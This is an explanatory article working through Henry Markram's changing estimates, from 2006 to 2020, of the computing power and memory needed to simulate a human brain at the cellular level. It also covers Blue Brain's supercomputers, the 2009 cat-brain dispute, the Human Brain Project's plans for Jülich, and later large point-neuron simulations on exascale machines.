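# Henry Markram's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain

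## What a cellular-level brain simulation has to compute

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, repeatedly said that simulating a human brain cell by cell would take an exascale supercomputer, which does 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. He founded the Blue Brain Project there in 2005 to rebuild mammalian brain tissue in software, using an IBM computer and laboratory measurements of neurons. The project started with a small piece of rat cortex, later worked towards a mouse brain, and closed in December 2024. Markram also conceived the Human Brain Project, which the European Union began to fund in 2013.

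Markram gets his figure by multiplying the number of neurons by the arithmetic needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. Most of the inputs are public, and the calculation is short enough to redo.

### Speed, memory and peak performance

Computer scientists measure computing speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition, multiplication or division. A teraflop machine does 10^12 per second, a petaflop machine 10^15 and an exaflop machine 10^18. Manufacturers usually quote peak performance, the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of its clock. Real programs reach only part of this peak. *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues, 2019) gives a peak of 1.3 teraflops for an Intel server processor with 18 cores, 2.3 billion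 ticks per second and 32 operations per core per tick.

Besides speed, the machine needs enough memory to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. If the model does not fit, it cannot run at all, whereas a machine that is too slow can still run it, only more slowly than real time. A simulation runs in real time if one second of brain activity takes one second to compute. A claim that some machine "can simulate the brain" is therefore incomplete unless it includes a ratio to real time.

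### Three levels of detail

The models that need the least computation use point neurons. A point neuron has no shape. It adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the simplest common version takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time.

Markram's estimate is for a cellular-level simulation, in which modellers divide each neuron's branching shape into short pieces called compartments. Each compartment has a single voltage and its own ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) counted by hand the operations needed to simulate one neuron, including its synapses. A point neuron took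 2.3 × 10^5 operations per second of brain time and a cellular-level neuron 8.5 × 10^9, about 37,000 times as many. Both researchers worked at Blue Brain, and their detailed neuron came from the project's own reconstruction of rat cortex.

The molecular level lies below that. Markram and Schürmann's 2008 slides, *Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, list what their electrical models left out, including glial cells, blood vessels, second messengers, biochemical pathways, proteins and genes. The extreme case is molecular dynamics, which simulates individual atoms. These simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while processes in an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

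### One time step

A cellular-level simulation advances in short time steps. Blue Brain used steps of 0.025 milliseconds, or 40,000 for each second of brain time, because the currents in a firing neuron change too fast for much longer steps. Each neuron in the project's later cortex model is described by an average of about 20,000 differential equations. Blue Brain ran its simulations in a program called NEURON, and *An Optimized Compute Engine for the NEURON Simulator* (Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens in each step.

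At the start of each time step, the program takes each spike due to arrive, finds the receiving synapse, and raises its conductance by an amount that depends on how heavily that synapse has been used in the last few moments.

The program then adds up the current through every channel and every synapse. The equations for the channels go back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked them out in 1952 from the giant axon of the squid. In the simplest case a channel's current is

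I = g × m × (v − E)

where g is the conductance with all gates open, m the fraction of gates now open, v the voltage of the compartment and E the voltage at which the current would stop.

Next comes the voltage itself. Current leaks out through the membrane and also flows along the branch into neighbouring compartments. The cable equation balances the two:

(d / 4R) × ∂²v/∂x² = c × ∂v/∂t + I(leak) + I(channels) + I(synapses)

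The left side is the current arriving along a branch of diameter d and internal resistance R. The right side is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacitance is c, plus the current that escapes through it. Each compartment's new voltage depends on its neighbours' new voltages, so the program has to solve for the whole neuron at once. Because a neuron's branches form a tree without loops, the program can eliminate unknowns from the tips inward and then substitute back outward, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of compartments. The code that Cremonesi and colleagues published does this in about eight operations per compartment.

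With the new voltage in hand, the program moves the gates. Each m drifts towards a resting value m∞ at a rate set by a time constant τ, and both depend on the voltage:

dm/dt = (m∞(v) − m) / τ(v)

This step requires many exponentials and divisions. Last, the program checks whether each neuron has crossed its firing threshold. At regular intervals, the processors exchange lists of the neurons that fired.

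Cremonesi and colleagues found that computing the currents and states of channels and synapses takes roughly 80% of the running time, while solving for the voltage and delivering spikes together take 10 to 20%. Nearly all of the arithmetic is done whether or not a neuron fires, so simulating a quiet brain takes about as much computation as simulating a busy one. In point-neuron simulations, by contrast, handling spikes takes most of the time.

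### The sum for one column

The steps above give a formula:

FLOPS = neurons × compartments per neuron × time steps per second × operations per compartment per step + a term for synapses

Blue Brain's first model was a neocortical column, a cylinder of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide. Markram and Schürmann gave its size as 10,000 neurons, 3.5 million compartments and 30 million synapses, or 350 compartments and 3,000 synapses per neuron. At 40,000 steps per second of brain time, simulating each second requires 1.4 × 10^11 compartment updates.

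The slides do not include the cost of one update, but two later papers supply it between them. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted 8.5 × 10^9 operations per neuron per second. Kumbhar and colleagues ran a circuit from the same reconstruction with 219,422 neurons and 99.6 million compartments, about 454 for each neuron. Dividing 8.5 × 10^9 by 40,000 steps and then by 454 compartments leaves about 470 operations per compartment per step. The synapses are already inside that number, so the separate term drops out:

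1.4 × 10^11 updates × 470 operations ≈ 6.6 × 10^13 FLOPS

The column would need about 66 teraflops to run in real time, roughly three times the peak speed of the machine Blue Brain had in 2008.

One way to check this result is to count the operations in the inner loops that Cremonesi and colleagues published. If an exponential counts as one operation, an ion channel takes about 30 operations per step and an excitatory synapse about 45. The 2008 column had around 20 channels per compartment, so channels and voltage need 85 teraflops and synapses another 54, for a total of about 140. That is twice the other result, probably because compartments in the later model have fewer channels on average. A factor of two is decent agreement given how rough both counts are.

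The thesis *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011) reproduces a comparison of neuron models with a much-quoted older figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. This figure describes the original squid model, which has sodium and potassium channels but no synapses, so it is a poor guide to a compartment with 20 kinds of channel and eight or nine synapses. Applied to 3.5 million compartments, it gives a far lower estimate of about 4 teraflops.

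### From a column to a brain

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons (Markram's round number), ten million times as many as the column. Simulating it in real time at the same level of detail would take 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPS (660 exaflops), assuming the machine always runs at its peak.

Multiplying Cremonesi and Schürmann's per-neuron counts by 10^11 shows how much the level of detail matters. Their middle model keeps the detailed synapses but treats each neuron as a point and lumps its synapses together, so it needs very little memory.

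| Model | Operations per neuron per second | Whole brain in real time | Memory for whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point neurons, simple synapses | 2.3 × 10^5 | 2.3 × 10^16 FLOPS | 27 petabytes |
| Point neurons, detailed synapses | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPS | 1 petabyte |
| Cellular level | 8.5 × 10^9 | 8.5 × 10^20 FLOPS | 290 petabytes |

(The cellular figure is a little above 6.6 × 10^20 because the newer neurons have 454 compartments instead of 350.)

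Running a simulation slower than real time lowers the required computing speed in proportion. A simulation that needs 6.6 × 10^20 FLOPS in real time needs 6.6 × 10^18 FLOPS at 100 times slower, and one exaflop at 660 times slower. Such slowdowns are common. *Distributed organization of a brain microcircuit analyzed by three-dimensional modeling* describes a model of the olfactory bulb with 4.7 million compartments, slightly more than the Blue Brain column had. Simulating 40 seconds took about nine hours on an IBM Blue Gene/Q, or about 800 times slower than real time.

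Dividing each neuron's branches into more compartments raises the estimate. Markram's early plans allowed for as many as 10,000 compartments per neuron, 29 times the number in the column. The total rises less than 29-fold, because cutting a branch into shorter pieces adds no synapses. If synapses make up most of the 66 teraflops, as the operation count for a synapse suggests, simulating the whole brain this finely would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOPS. If every short piece has 20 channels, it would take about 2.5 × 10^22. Nobody knows how many compartments are necessary, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five are enough in many situations.

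All these figures assume peak performance, which the simulation falls far short of. It performs only about 0.27 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. The Intel processor described above could do more than 12 in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that all 18 cores together could run about four detailed neurons in real time, which is 2.5% of peak. An exaflop machine with the same efficiency would need more than seven hours to simulate one second of human brain activity, close to the half a day that Markram and Schürmann gave in 2008. At half a day per second, one simulated hour would take about five years. The exascale figure is therefore consistent with the sum above if it refers to a simulation that runs tens of thousands of times slower than real time.

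The efficiency will differ on other hardware. Cremonesi and Schürmann expected a chip resembling a graphics processor to run the same models seven to nine times faster, largely because its memory is faster. They also found that adding processors stops helping after a point. Every processor must receive data on which neurons fired before it can continue, and in a large cluster the delay in passing those messages eventually exceeds the time spent on arithmetic. They predicted that a single core would take about three seconds to simulate one second of activity in one detailed neuron. They concluded that fast brain-scale simulations were unlikely on general-purpose supercomputers in the near future, even if peak speeds improved a great deal.

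At 2.9 megabytes per neuron, a cellular-level simulation of a human brain needs about 290 petabytes of memory, however slowly it runs. The estimate in the 2008 slides was about 100 petabytes. The higher figure covers only the numbers used in the calculations, and working software adds overhead. When Kumbhar and colleagues rewrote the core of NEURON to save memory, the same models needed only a seventh to a quarter as much memory as before.

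## 2005 to 2012: from a million-fold increase to one exaflop

Markram's first estimates were multiples of the power of Blue Brain's first computer, an IBM Blue Gene/L. This type of supercomputer is made of thousands of fairly slow processors. Blue Brain's had 8,192 of them in four racks, each rack the size of a refrigerator. Each processor ran at 700 million ticks per second and could do at most four operations per tick, which gave it a peak of 2.8 gigaflops (2.8 × 10^9 FLOPS).

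Markram gave the peak speed of the whole machine as 22.4 teraflops. The press reports *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) and *Mind over matter* (Fitzgerald, 2006) give 22.8, but the difference is only rounding. A program could reach either figure only by using the paired arithmetic units on every clock cycle, and ordinary code had about half that peak available.

The simplest way to use the machine was to simulate one neuron on each processor and represent axons as messages between processors. The column had 10,000 neurons and the machine had 8,192 processors, so some processors had to simulate two. Markram wrote that a processor could simulate up to ten, and that the machine could therefore simulate as many as 100,000 complex neurons (8,192 × 10 is closer to 82,000). It could instead simulate 100 million simple ones.

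Storing the results was a problem from the start. In a talk at IBM's Almaden research centre, *The Blue Brain Project and the Emergence of Perceptions*, Markram (2006) put the simulation's output at about a terabyte per simulated second. The project used a second supercomputer, with 300 gigabytes of shared memory, to look at the output and decide what to keep. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would produce ten million terabytes per simulated second.

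### The 2006 estimate

In a February 2006 opinion article, Markram wrote that computing power had to grow about a million-fold before anyone could simulate a human brain of 100 billion neurons in the same detail as the column. A million times 22.4 teraflops is 2.2 × 10^19 FLOPS, or 22 exaflops.

He expected to need much less than that in practice. Better algorithms that used all the available FLOPS could save two to three orders of magnitude, leaving between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 FLOPS. Reprogrammable chips configured for the task might provide a further gain of up to 100 times, and chips designed solely to solve the neuron equations another 10 to 100 times. Multiplied together, these gains come to between 10^5 and 10^7. The million-fold increase he needed is in the middle of that range, which is presumably why he concluded that simulating a human brain could be possible in principle with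 the technology of 2006.

None of these gains had been achieved yet, and the first looks too big. Cremonesi and Schürmann later predicted 2.5% of peak performance for a different processor, on which even perfect use of the hardware would have brought only a 40-fold improvement. To gain a factor of 100 or 1,000, the programmers would also have had to find a way to do less arithmetic.

The million is also a problem because going from the column's 10,000 neurons to the human brain's 10^11 is a factor of ten million. A million-fold increase fits only if the starting point is the 100,000 neurons that Markram said the machine could hold. (A million is also roughly the number of columns in the human brain according to the Almaden talk, which puts around 100,000 neurons in each, ten times as many as in a rat's column.) Starting from the 10,000-neuron column instead gives 2.2 × 10^20 FLOPS, about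 a third of the 6.6 × 10^20 that the cost formula gives for a human brain in real time.

A machine that can hold 100,000 neurons may still simulate them slower than real time. At 6.6 × 10^9 operations per neuron per second, simulating them in real time requires 660 teraflops, about 30 times Blue Gene/L's peak. A machine a million times as powerful as Blue Gene/L would fall short of real time by the same factor when simulating a human brain. Markram wrote that better algorithms could bring simulations of the column close to real time, but he did not make better algorithms a condition for simulating the whole brain.

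Markram thought a cellular-level model of the entire brain would probably take another decade, but said he might be off by a decade or two. He sounded less confident three months later, when Fitzgerald quotes him telling an audience at Boston University that the project "is probably going to outlive all of us".

### Electricity bills and laptops

By March 2008 the column was running, and Markram told Lehrer that computers were now the only thing holding the project back. He estimated that simulating a human brain would require processing about 500 petabytes of data. With the chips of the day, the machine would cover several football fields and use about $3 billion of electricity a year. He still expected one machine to run a model of the entire human brain within ten years.

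The 500 petabytes work out to 5 megabytes per neuron, compared with 2.9 megabytes in Cremonesi and Schürmann's count, so the two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude. Assuming a price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $3 billion would buy a constant 3.4 gigawatts for a year. Lehrer's article doesn't give a FLOPS figure for the whole brain.

In a talk called *Designing the Human Mind*, Markram said that simulating a human brain needed machines 20,000 times more powerful than today's. A video of the talk went online in 2009, but he probably gave it in early 2008. Mind Hacks' *A bolt from the Blue Brain* (2008) linked to a video with that title in October 2008, and the conference programme on the events site Upcoming (2008) lists a talk by Markram with the same title in New York on 4 April.

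What he meant by today's machines is less clear. His estimate comes to 4.5 × 10^17 FLOPS, about half an exaflop, if he meant Blue Brain's own computer, and 7 exaflops if he meant a 64-rack Blue Gene/L, which had a peak of 360 teraflops. Either way, he was already close to the exascale figure three years before he used the word "exascale".

Markram's best-known promise includes no figure for computing power. In the TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) said of building a human brain, "We can do it within 10 years". He said the calculations for one neuron take one laptop, so a column takes 10,000 laptops, which IBM could pack into the size of a refrigerator. On Blue Gene/L, each neuron actually had at most one 2.8-gigaflop processor, about a third of what Cremonesi and Schürmann's count requires for real time.

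### The cat brain dispute

A few months after the TED talk, another group appeared to have overtaken Markram. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM presented a simulation that, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), had nearly as many neurons and synapses as a cat's brain. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. The group used Dawn, a Blue Gene/P (the successor to Blue Gene/L) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory.

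Markram wrote a furious letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. He called the announcement a scam. Modha's model used point neurons, which in Markram's view left out 99.999% of the brain. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him as writing that it was "no big deal to simulate a billion points interacting" on a big enough computer.

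The arithmetic supports Markram on the size of the gap between the two kinds of model. A cat's cortex has nearly a billion neurons. Using Cremonesi and Schürmann's counts, a billion of the simplest point neurons need 230 teraflops in real time, less than half of Dawn's peak of roughly 500 teraflops. A billion cellular-level neurons need 8.5 exaflops.

Blue Brain's model also needed far more memory per neuron. The cat cortex has more than six trillion synapses, which take up about 100 terabytes at the 16 bytes that Modha's group used for each, and this fits in Dawn's memory. At 2.9 megabytes per neuron, Dawn could hold only about 50 million of Blue Brain's neurons, a quarter of a rat brain. A simulation's neuron count therefore means very little without its level of detail. Scientific American noted that both models ran much slower than real time.

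Markram himself had written in 2006 that the 100 million simple neurons his machine could handle were about as many neurons as a mouse has, although he did not call them a mouse brain.

Modha's group had deliberately chosen point neurons. They argued that neurons communicate by spikes, so a network that reproduces the brain's pattern of spikes has reproduced its computation, even if it omits what happens inside each cell. Markram believed that perceptions form in the voltages across the neurons' branches and that spikes only update them, so a model without branches would lack the essential part. If Modha is right, most of the computing power in Markram's estimate would be used to simulate detail that doesn't affect what the brain computes.

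The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought the letter had cast doubt on both projects. In a book excerpt in Scientific American, *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he wrote that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and that Blue Brain had no well-defined test of success either.

### One exaflop

Blue Brain had moved to its own Blue Gene/P by the time Markram next gave a date. *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), an interview for *Discover* magazine, describes four racks with more than 16,000 processors, a peak of 56 teraflops and a price of $2 million per rack.

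According to Kushner, each processor simulated about a thousand neurons. That would make 16 million in all, but the trial runs had covered only a single column. A thousand cellular-level neurons need 2.9 gigabytes of memory, and Dawn, a larger machine of the same type, had about one gigabyte per processor. Either the simulated neurons were much simpler than cellular-level ones or Kushner's number is wrong.

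Markram told Kushner that the computers needed to simulate a human brain would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a billion. At $2 million for 14 teraflops, an exaflop would have cost about $143 billion. If he already had an exaflop in mind, he was counting on prices falling by more than 99%.

According to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?*, Markram said in a June 2011 keynote at the International Supercomputing Conference in Hamburg that "we'd need about an exascale" to reach the human brain at the cellular level. He called 2023 a realistic date only if research funding and computers developed as expected.

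A later version of Kushner's *The Man Who Builds Brains* says the first human brain simulations would require 10^18 calculations per second, a figure absent from the 2010 text. The later version gives Markram's age as 49 instead of 47 and says a European funding decision is expected "next year", so it probably dates from late 2011, after the Hamburg speech.

Markram published his fullest estimate in June 2012, in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He wrote that petaflops were enough to model a rat brain of 200 million neurons at the cellular level, but that a human brain of 89 billion neurons needed an exascale supercomputer. Even that machine could not simulate the human brain at the molecular level. He expected the first exascale computers around 2020, each using about 20 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the power implied by the 2008 electricity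 bill.

The scaling from rat to human is sound. Markram's example of a petascale machine was a Blue Gene with close to 300,000 processors in 72 racks, which at 14 teraflops per rack is almost exactly one petaflop. If a rat brain needs one petaflop, a human brain needs 0.45 exaflops, because it has 445 times as many neurons.

The rat figure, however, holds only for a slow simulation. At 6.6 × 10^9 operations per neuron per second, 200 million neurons need 1.3 exaflops in real time. A petaflop machine at its peak would therefore simulate the rat brain about 1,300 times slower than real time, and an exaflop machine would simulate a human brain hundreds of times slower than real time. Markram did not specify a simulation speed for any of his whole-brain figures between 2006 and 2012. The promise that he would "soon" simulate a whole rat brain in real time comes from TED's note about the speaker,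 not from his talk.

The print edition, Markram (2012), has a chart of computing speed against memory, with five models on it:

- a single neuron in 2005
- a column of 10,000 neurons in 2008
- 100 columns in 2011
- a rodent brain, 100 times larger again, in 2014
- a human brain, 1,000 times the rodent's, in 2023

Multiplying the steps gives 10^11 neurons. The speed axis runs from a gigaflop to an exaflop, and the memory axis from a megabyte to an exabyte. The caption puts the column in the teraflop range and the whole brains at the petascale and exascale.

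The chart's memory axis starts at one megabyte. If one neuron needs that much memory, 10^11 neurons need 100 petabytes, the same figure as in Markram and Schürmann's 2008 slides. If one neuron needs a gigaflop of computing speed, however, 10^11 neurons need 100 exaflops, which is beyond the chart's range.

An exaflop shared among 10^11 neurons provides 0.01 gigaflops per neuron, 220 times less than the 2.2 gigaflops per neuron that Blue Gene/L provided for the column. Markram did not explain the difference in these statements. In 2006 he had hoped that better algorithms would save two to three orders of magnitude of computing power, a range that includes this difference, so he may have been counting on that saving, or he may have accepted a slower simulation.

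His target dates moved as well:

| Statement | Computing power for a human brain | Human brain by | Rodent brain by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2006 | 22 exaflops, before savings | about 2016 | no date |
| March 2008 (Lehrer) | 500 petabytes of data, no speed | 2018 or sooner | 2010 |
| TED, 2009 (Markram) | no figure | 2019 | no date |
| February 2010 (Kushner) | no figure | 2020 | 2013 |
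| June 2011 (insideHPC) | about 1 exaflop | 2023 | no date |
| June 2012 (Markram) | 1 exaflop | 2020 in the text, 2023 in the chart | 2014 |

In six years the date for a human brain moved back by up to seven.

### Wiring that nobody can measure

Many neuroscientists doubted that computing power was the main obstacle. At a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in January 2012, Markram faced many sceptical comments, including "It's crap", according to Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*. One of the critics' main objections was that a simulation has to connect its neurons correctly, and nobody can measure the 100 trillion synapses of a human brain.

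Markram agreed that nobody could measure all the connections in a brain, and replied in Scientific American that he did not intend to. A developing brain builds its connections by following rules, so his team would work out those rules and use a computer to generate the wiring from them.

Blue Brain had already done this for the column. Its software placed the neurons in their layers, then repeatedly shifted and rotated them and checked where axons touched dendrites, the branches that receive signals, until the touches matched statistics from real tissue. According to Markram, there were about 100 million touches to check, and only about a tenth of the pairs of neurons that touched formed a working connection. In his 2006 article he wrote that finding the touches took much more computation than simulating the column.

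In Scientific American, Seung criticized the method as a version of Peters' Rule, which holds that axons and dendrites meet by accident and form a synapse at each meeting point with some fixed probability. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and he expected many more. He argued that incorrect wiring would make the simulation wrong too, although Markram could add measured connections later.

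Seung also pointed out that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a nervous system. Biologists had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, because they lacked good models of its neurons and did not know which synapses were excitatory.

The objection has little effect on the exascale figure. A simulated synapse takes the same arithmetic whichever two neurons it connects, so a wrongly wired brain needs as much computing power as a correctly wired one. The objection matters far more for what researchers could learn from the simulation. Rules might produce a typical human brain if Markram's team could find them all, but they could not reproduce the connections formed by one person's experience, so copying a particular person's brain would still require measuring its wiring.

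## 2013 to 2026: exascale machines arrive, and what was simulated

Early in 2013 the European Union picked the Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with about a billion euros to spend over ten years. Markram could now try to influence the design of the exascale machine he wanted.

Markram told TOP500 (2013), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, "We need exascale to get to a first draft of the human brain". He said most manufacturers expected to have an exascale machine with enough memory by 2020, or 2023 at the latest. Even then, his team would have to use multi-scale models, which simulate some parts of the brain in more detail than others. He had made a slightly stronger claim in 2012, when he presented an exaflop as enough to simulate the whole brain at the cellular level.

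In his exascale statements of 2011 and 2012, Markram did not say how fast the simulation would run. In Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he said his simulated brains would control virtual agents in virtual worlds but would learn "in slow motion", even on an exascale supercomputer. This suggests that, at least by then, the exascale figure did not assume the simulation would run in real time.

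### The supercomputer planned for Jülich

The Human Brain Project wanted its main supercomputer at Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. According to insideHPC's *Human Brain Project Seeks HPC Proposals* (2014), the project planned to build it in stages over a decade, up to the exascale speed needed for a cellular simulation of the complete human brain. In *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* (December 2014), Bernd Mohr of the Jülich centre put the intermediate stage at about 50 petaflops between 2016 and 2018. Based on suppliers' roadmaps, he expected exascale machines around 2021 or 2022.

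Mohr expected exascale machines to arrive eventually, whatever the project did. He doubted they would suit brain simulation, which needed both much more memory than manufacturers were planning and a way for scientists to watch and steer a simulation while it ran.

The 50-petaflop machine did not arrive on schedule. In September 2016 Jülich started up two small pilot systems, JULIA from Cray and JURON from IBM and Nvidia (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *Human Brain Project*, 2016). Feldman described them as tests for a much larger machine (*Jülich Supercomputing Centre Deploys Cray and IBM Systems for Human Brain Project*, 2016). Much of the testing used NEST, a simulator for point neurons, although the plan had been for cellular models. In January 2018 Jülich ordered a computer from the French company Atos, and the Human Brain Project would use it (Feldman, *Atos Will Build Germany's Fastest Supercomputer*,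 2018). It would run at 12 petaflops, about a quarter of the planned speed.

Medical Xpress' *Human Brain Project* (2021) reports a *Science* article in which two of the project's leaders, the brain scientist Katrin Amunts and the supercomputing expert Thomas Lippert, still argued that brain research would ultimately need exascale computing. By then, though, the project planned to use shared machines. *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* describes a network of European computing centres called Fenix, and researchers preparing brain programs for general-purpose exascale machines due in 2023 or 2024. Jülich completed its exascale machine, JUPITER, in 2025, two years after the Human Brain Project ended.

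### Blue Brain runs short of memory

Blue Brain had its own computers during these years. In 2013 it installed an IBM Blue Gene/Q at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. CSCS's page *Blue Brain 4* lists 65,536 cores in four racks, a peak of 839 teraflops and 65 terabytes of memory. The goal was to simulate a brain "at the rodent's scale", about 200 million neurons.

The peak was 15 times that of the Blue Gene/P it replaced, but the memory was only four times as large. Medical Xpress' *Neuroscience to benefit from hybrid supercomputer memory* (2013), a press release from Markram's university, warned that this much memory might not be enough even for a mouse brain of 70 million neurons. At the 2.9 megabytes per cellular-level neuron that Cremonesi and Schürmann counted, the machine's 65 terabytes could hold about 22 million neurons, less than a third of that mouse brain.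 The whole mouse brain would need about 200 terabytes, and 200 million neurons would need 580 terabytes.

IBM, the university and ETH Zürich tried to close the gap with hybrid memory, adding 128 terabytes of flash to the ordinary working memory. Flash, the kind of memory in a USB stick, is much cheaper and keeps its contents without power. The two together could hold about 66 million neurons, almost a whole mouse brain. But flash is slower, and a cellular-level simulation updates nearly everything at every time step, 40,000 times per simulated second. A neuron stored in flash would slow down all the others, since they have to wait for its spikes. Flash is therefore more useful for data the program needs only occasionally, such as saved results.

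The next machine, Blue Brain 5, went into production in April 2018. Feldman (2018), in *Blue Brain Project Installs HPE Supercomputer*, gives a peak of just over one petaflop and 94 terabytes of memory. (CSCS's *Blue Brain 5* lists "0.8TFlops", presumably a misprint for petaflops.) Blue Brain 5's peak was only about a fifth higher than its predecessor's five years earlier. Feldman says this was because memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processors, mattered more for this work than FLOPS.

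How much more can be worked out from the specifications. CSCS gives a total bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second. With the 0.27 operations per byte that Cremonesi and colleagues measured, the processors receive enough data for

64 × 10^12 bytes per second × 0.27 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 FLOPS

or 17 teraflops, less than 2% of the machine's peak. That is enough to simulate about 2,000 cellular-level neurons in real time. The 11 million neurons of a mouse neocortex would fit in memory, but each simulated second would take an hour and a half. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would not shorten that at all.

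Blue Brain also worked on the problem in software. NEURON lets users inspect or change any part of a neuron at any time, which requires many small records that point to one another. Kumbhar and colleagues wrote a stripped-down engine, CoreNEURON, which runs the finished model and discards most of these records. The bookkeeping for each synapse, for example, shrank from 56 bytes to 8. CoreNEURON also stores the same variable for all channels of one type side by side, so that a processor can fetch and update several values at once. As a result, models ran two to seven times faster. When a network is too large for NEURON to build all at once, NEURON builds it in pieces and writes each to disk, and CoreNEURON then loads them all.

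The memory savings, up to a factor of seven, all came from reducing overhead. More efficient software cannot reduce memory use below 2.9 megabytes per neuron without simplifying the model.

### The models Blue Brain built

Markram's 2012 chart put the simulation of 100 columns, or a million neurons, in 2011 and the simulation of a rodent brain in 2014. In October 2015, he and a large team published a reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex in the journal *Cell*. It had about 31,000 neurons, three times as many as the 2008 column, and nearly 40 million synapses. Simulating it required solving over 600 million equations at every time step.

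In 2019, Kumbhar and colleagues tested CoreNEURON on larger cellular-level models, including a rat cortex circuit with 219,422 neurons and 873 million synapses, and a model of the CA1 region of the rat hippocampus with 789,595 neurons and 362 million synapses. The hippocampus model has about 0.4% of the neurons that Markram had expected to simulate by 2014.

In 2020 Markram answered questions in Ruairi Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three* about the targets he had missed. By then the project was preparing a paper on a cortical region of around 2 million neurons. It also had an algorithm that generated a wiring diagram of the mouse neocortex, with 88 billion synapses between 11 million neurons, though this was not yet a simulation. Markram now expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028. The project closed in December 2024.

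When asked whether he had failed to build a brain in ten years, Markram said that his public statements had been "vision statements" and that the grants specified more modest milestones. He attributed the delay mainly to a lack of data. He had expected neuroscientists to adopt open science quickly and put their measurements in shared databases, but most had not. In 2008, by contrast, he had told Lehrer that only computers were holding the project back.

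Nine years after the Hamburg speech, Markram's estimate had hardly changed. He told Mackenzie that simulating a human brain would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one Blue Brain was using. That computer, Blue Brain 5, had a speed of one petaflop, so he was describing a machine of about an exaflop. But he also said that Moore's law was slowing down, that simulating the human brain would take "every trick in the box", and that it was not yet on the project's roadmap.

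The factor of 1,000 is roughly the ratio of neurons in a human brain to neurons in a mouse brain. It is therefore valid only if Blue Brain 5 could simulate a whole mouse brain, but the machine's memory could hold less than half of one.

### Exascale machines and point neurons

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first publicly announced exascale computer in May 2022, with a measured speed of 1.1 exaflops. Aurora and El Capitan, also in the United States, followed in 2024, and JUPITER in 2025. China reportedly had two exascale machines by 2023 but did not enter them in the TOP500 list. Since June 2026 the fastest has been LineShine in Shenzhen, China. The roadmaps that Mohr quoted were right. Markram forecast the hardware much better than the brain models, and his 2012 guess that an exascale machine would arrive in 2020 was only two years early.

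The simulations with the most neurons in these years used point neurons, which Markram had dismissed in the cat brain dispute. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists several that ran on Japan's K computer, a ten-petaflop machine. One had 68 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum, and ran 416 times slower than real time. The table compares the main runs.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Times slower than real time |
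| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | K computer | 2,481 |
| Sheet of cortex, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point neurons | K computer | 322 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Cellular level | Fugaku | 32 |
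| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | LineShine | not reported |

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, by the team behind the 2019 run, predicted that exascale computers would be able to run realistic spiking networks of the whole human brain. This has come true in terms of the number of neurons.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Twin Brain, using brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each three-millimetre cube of tissue and how strongly to connect the cubes. Each neuron in the cortex received about 1,000 synapses and each one in the cerebellum about 100, so the model had far fewer synapses than a real brain. The simulation slowed as the network became more active, running 65 times slower than real time at seven spikes per neuron per second and 119 times slower at 30. Lu and colleagues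 found that communication and memory access limited its speed, rather than arithmetic. They then fitted the model to a person's scans during a visual task and reported a correlation above 0.65 between the model's activity and the scans. Because of the fitting, this correlation is weak evidence of whether the model would have behaved like a brain by itself.

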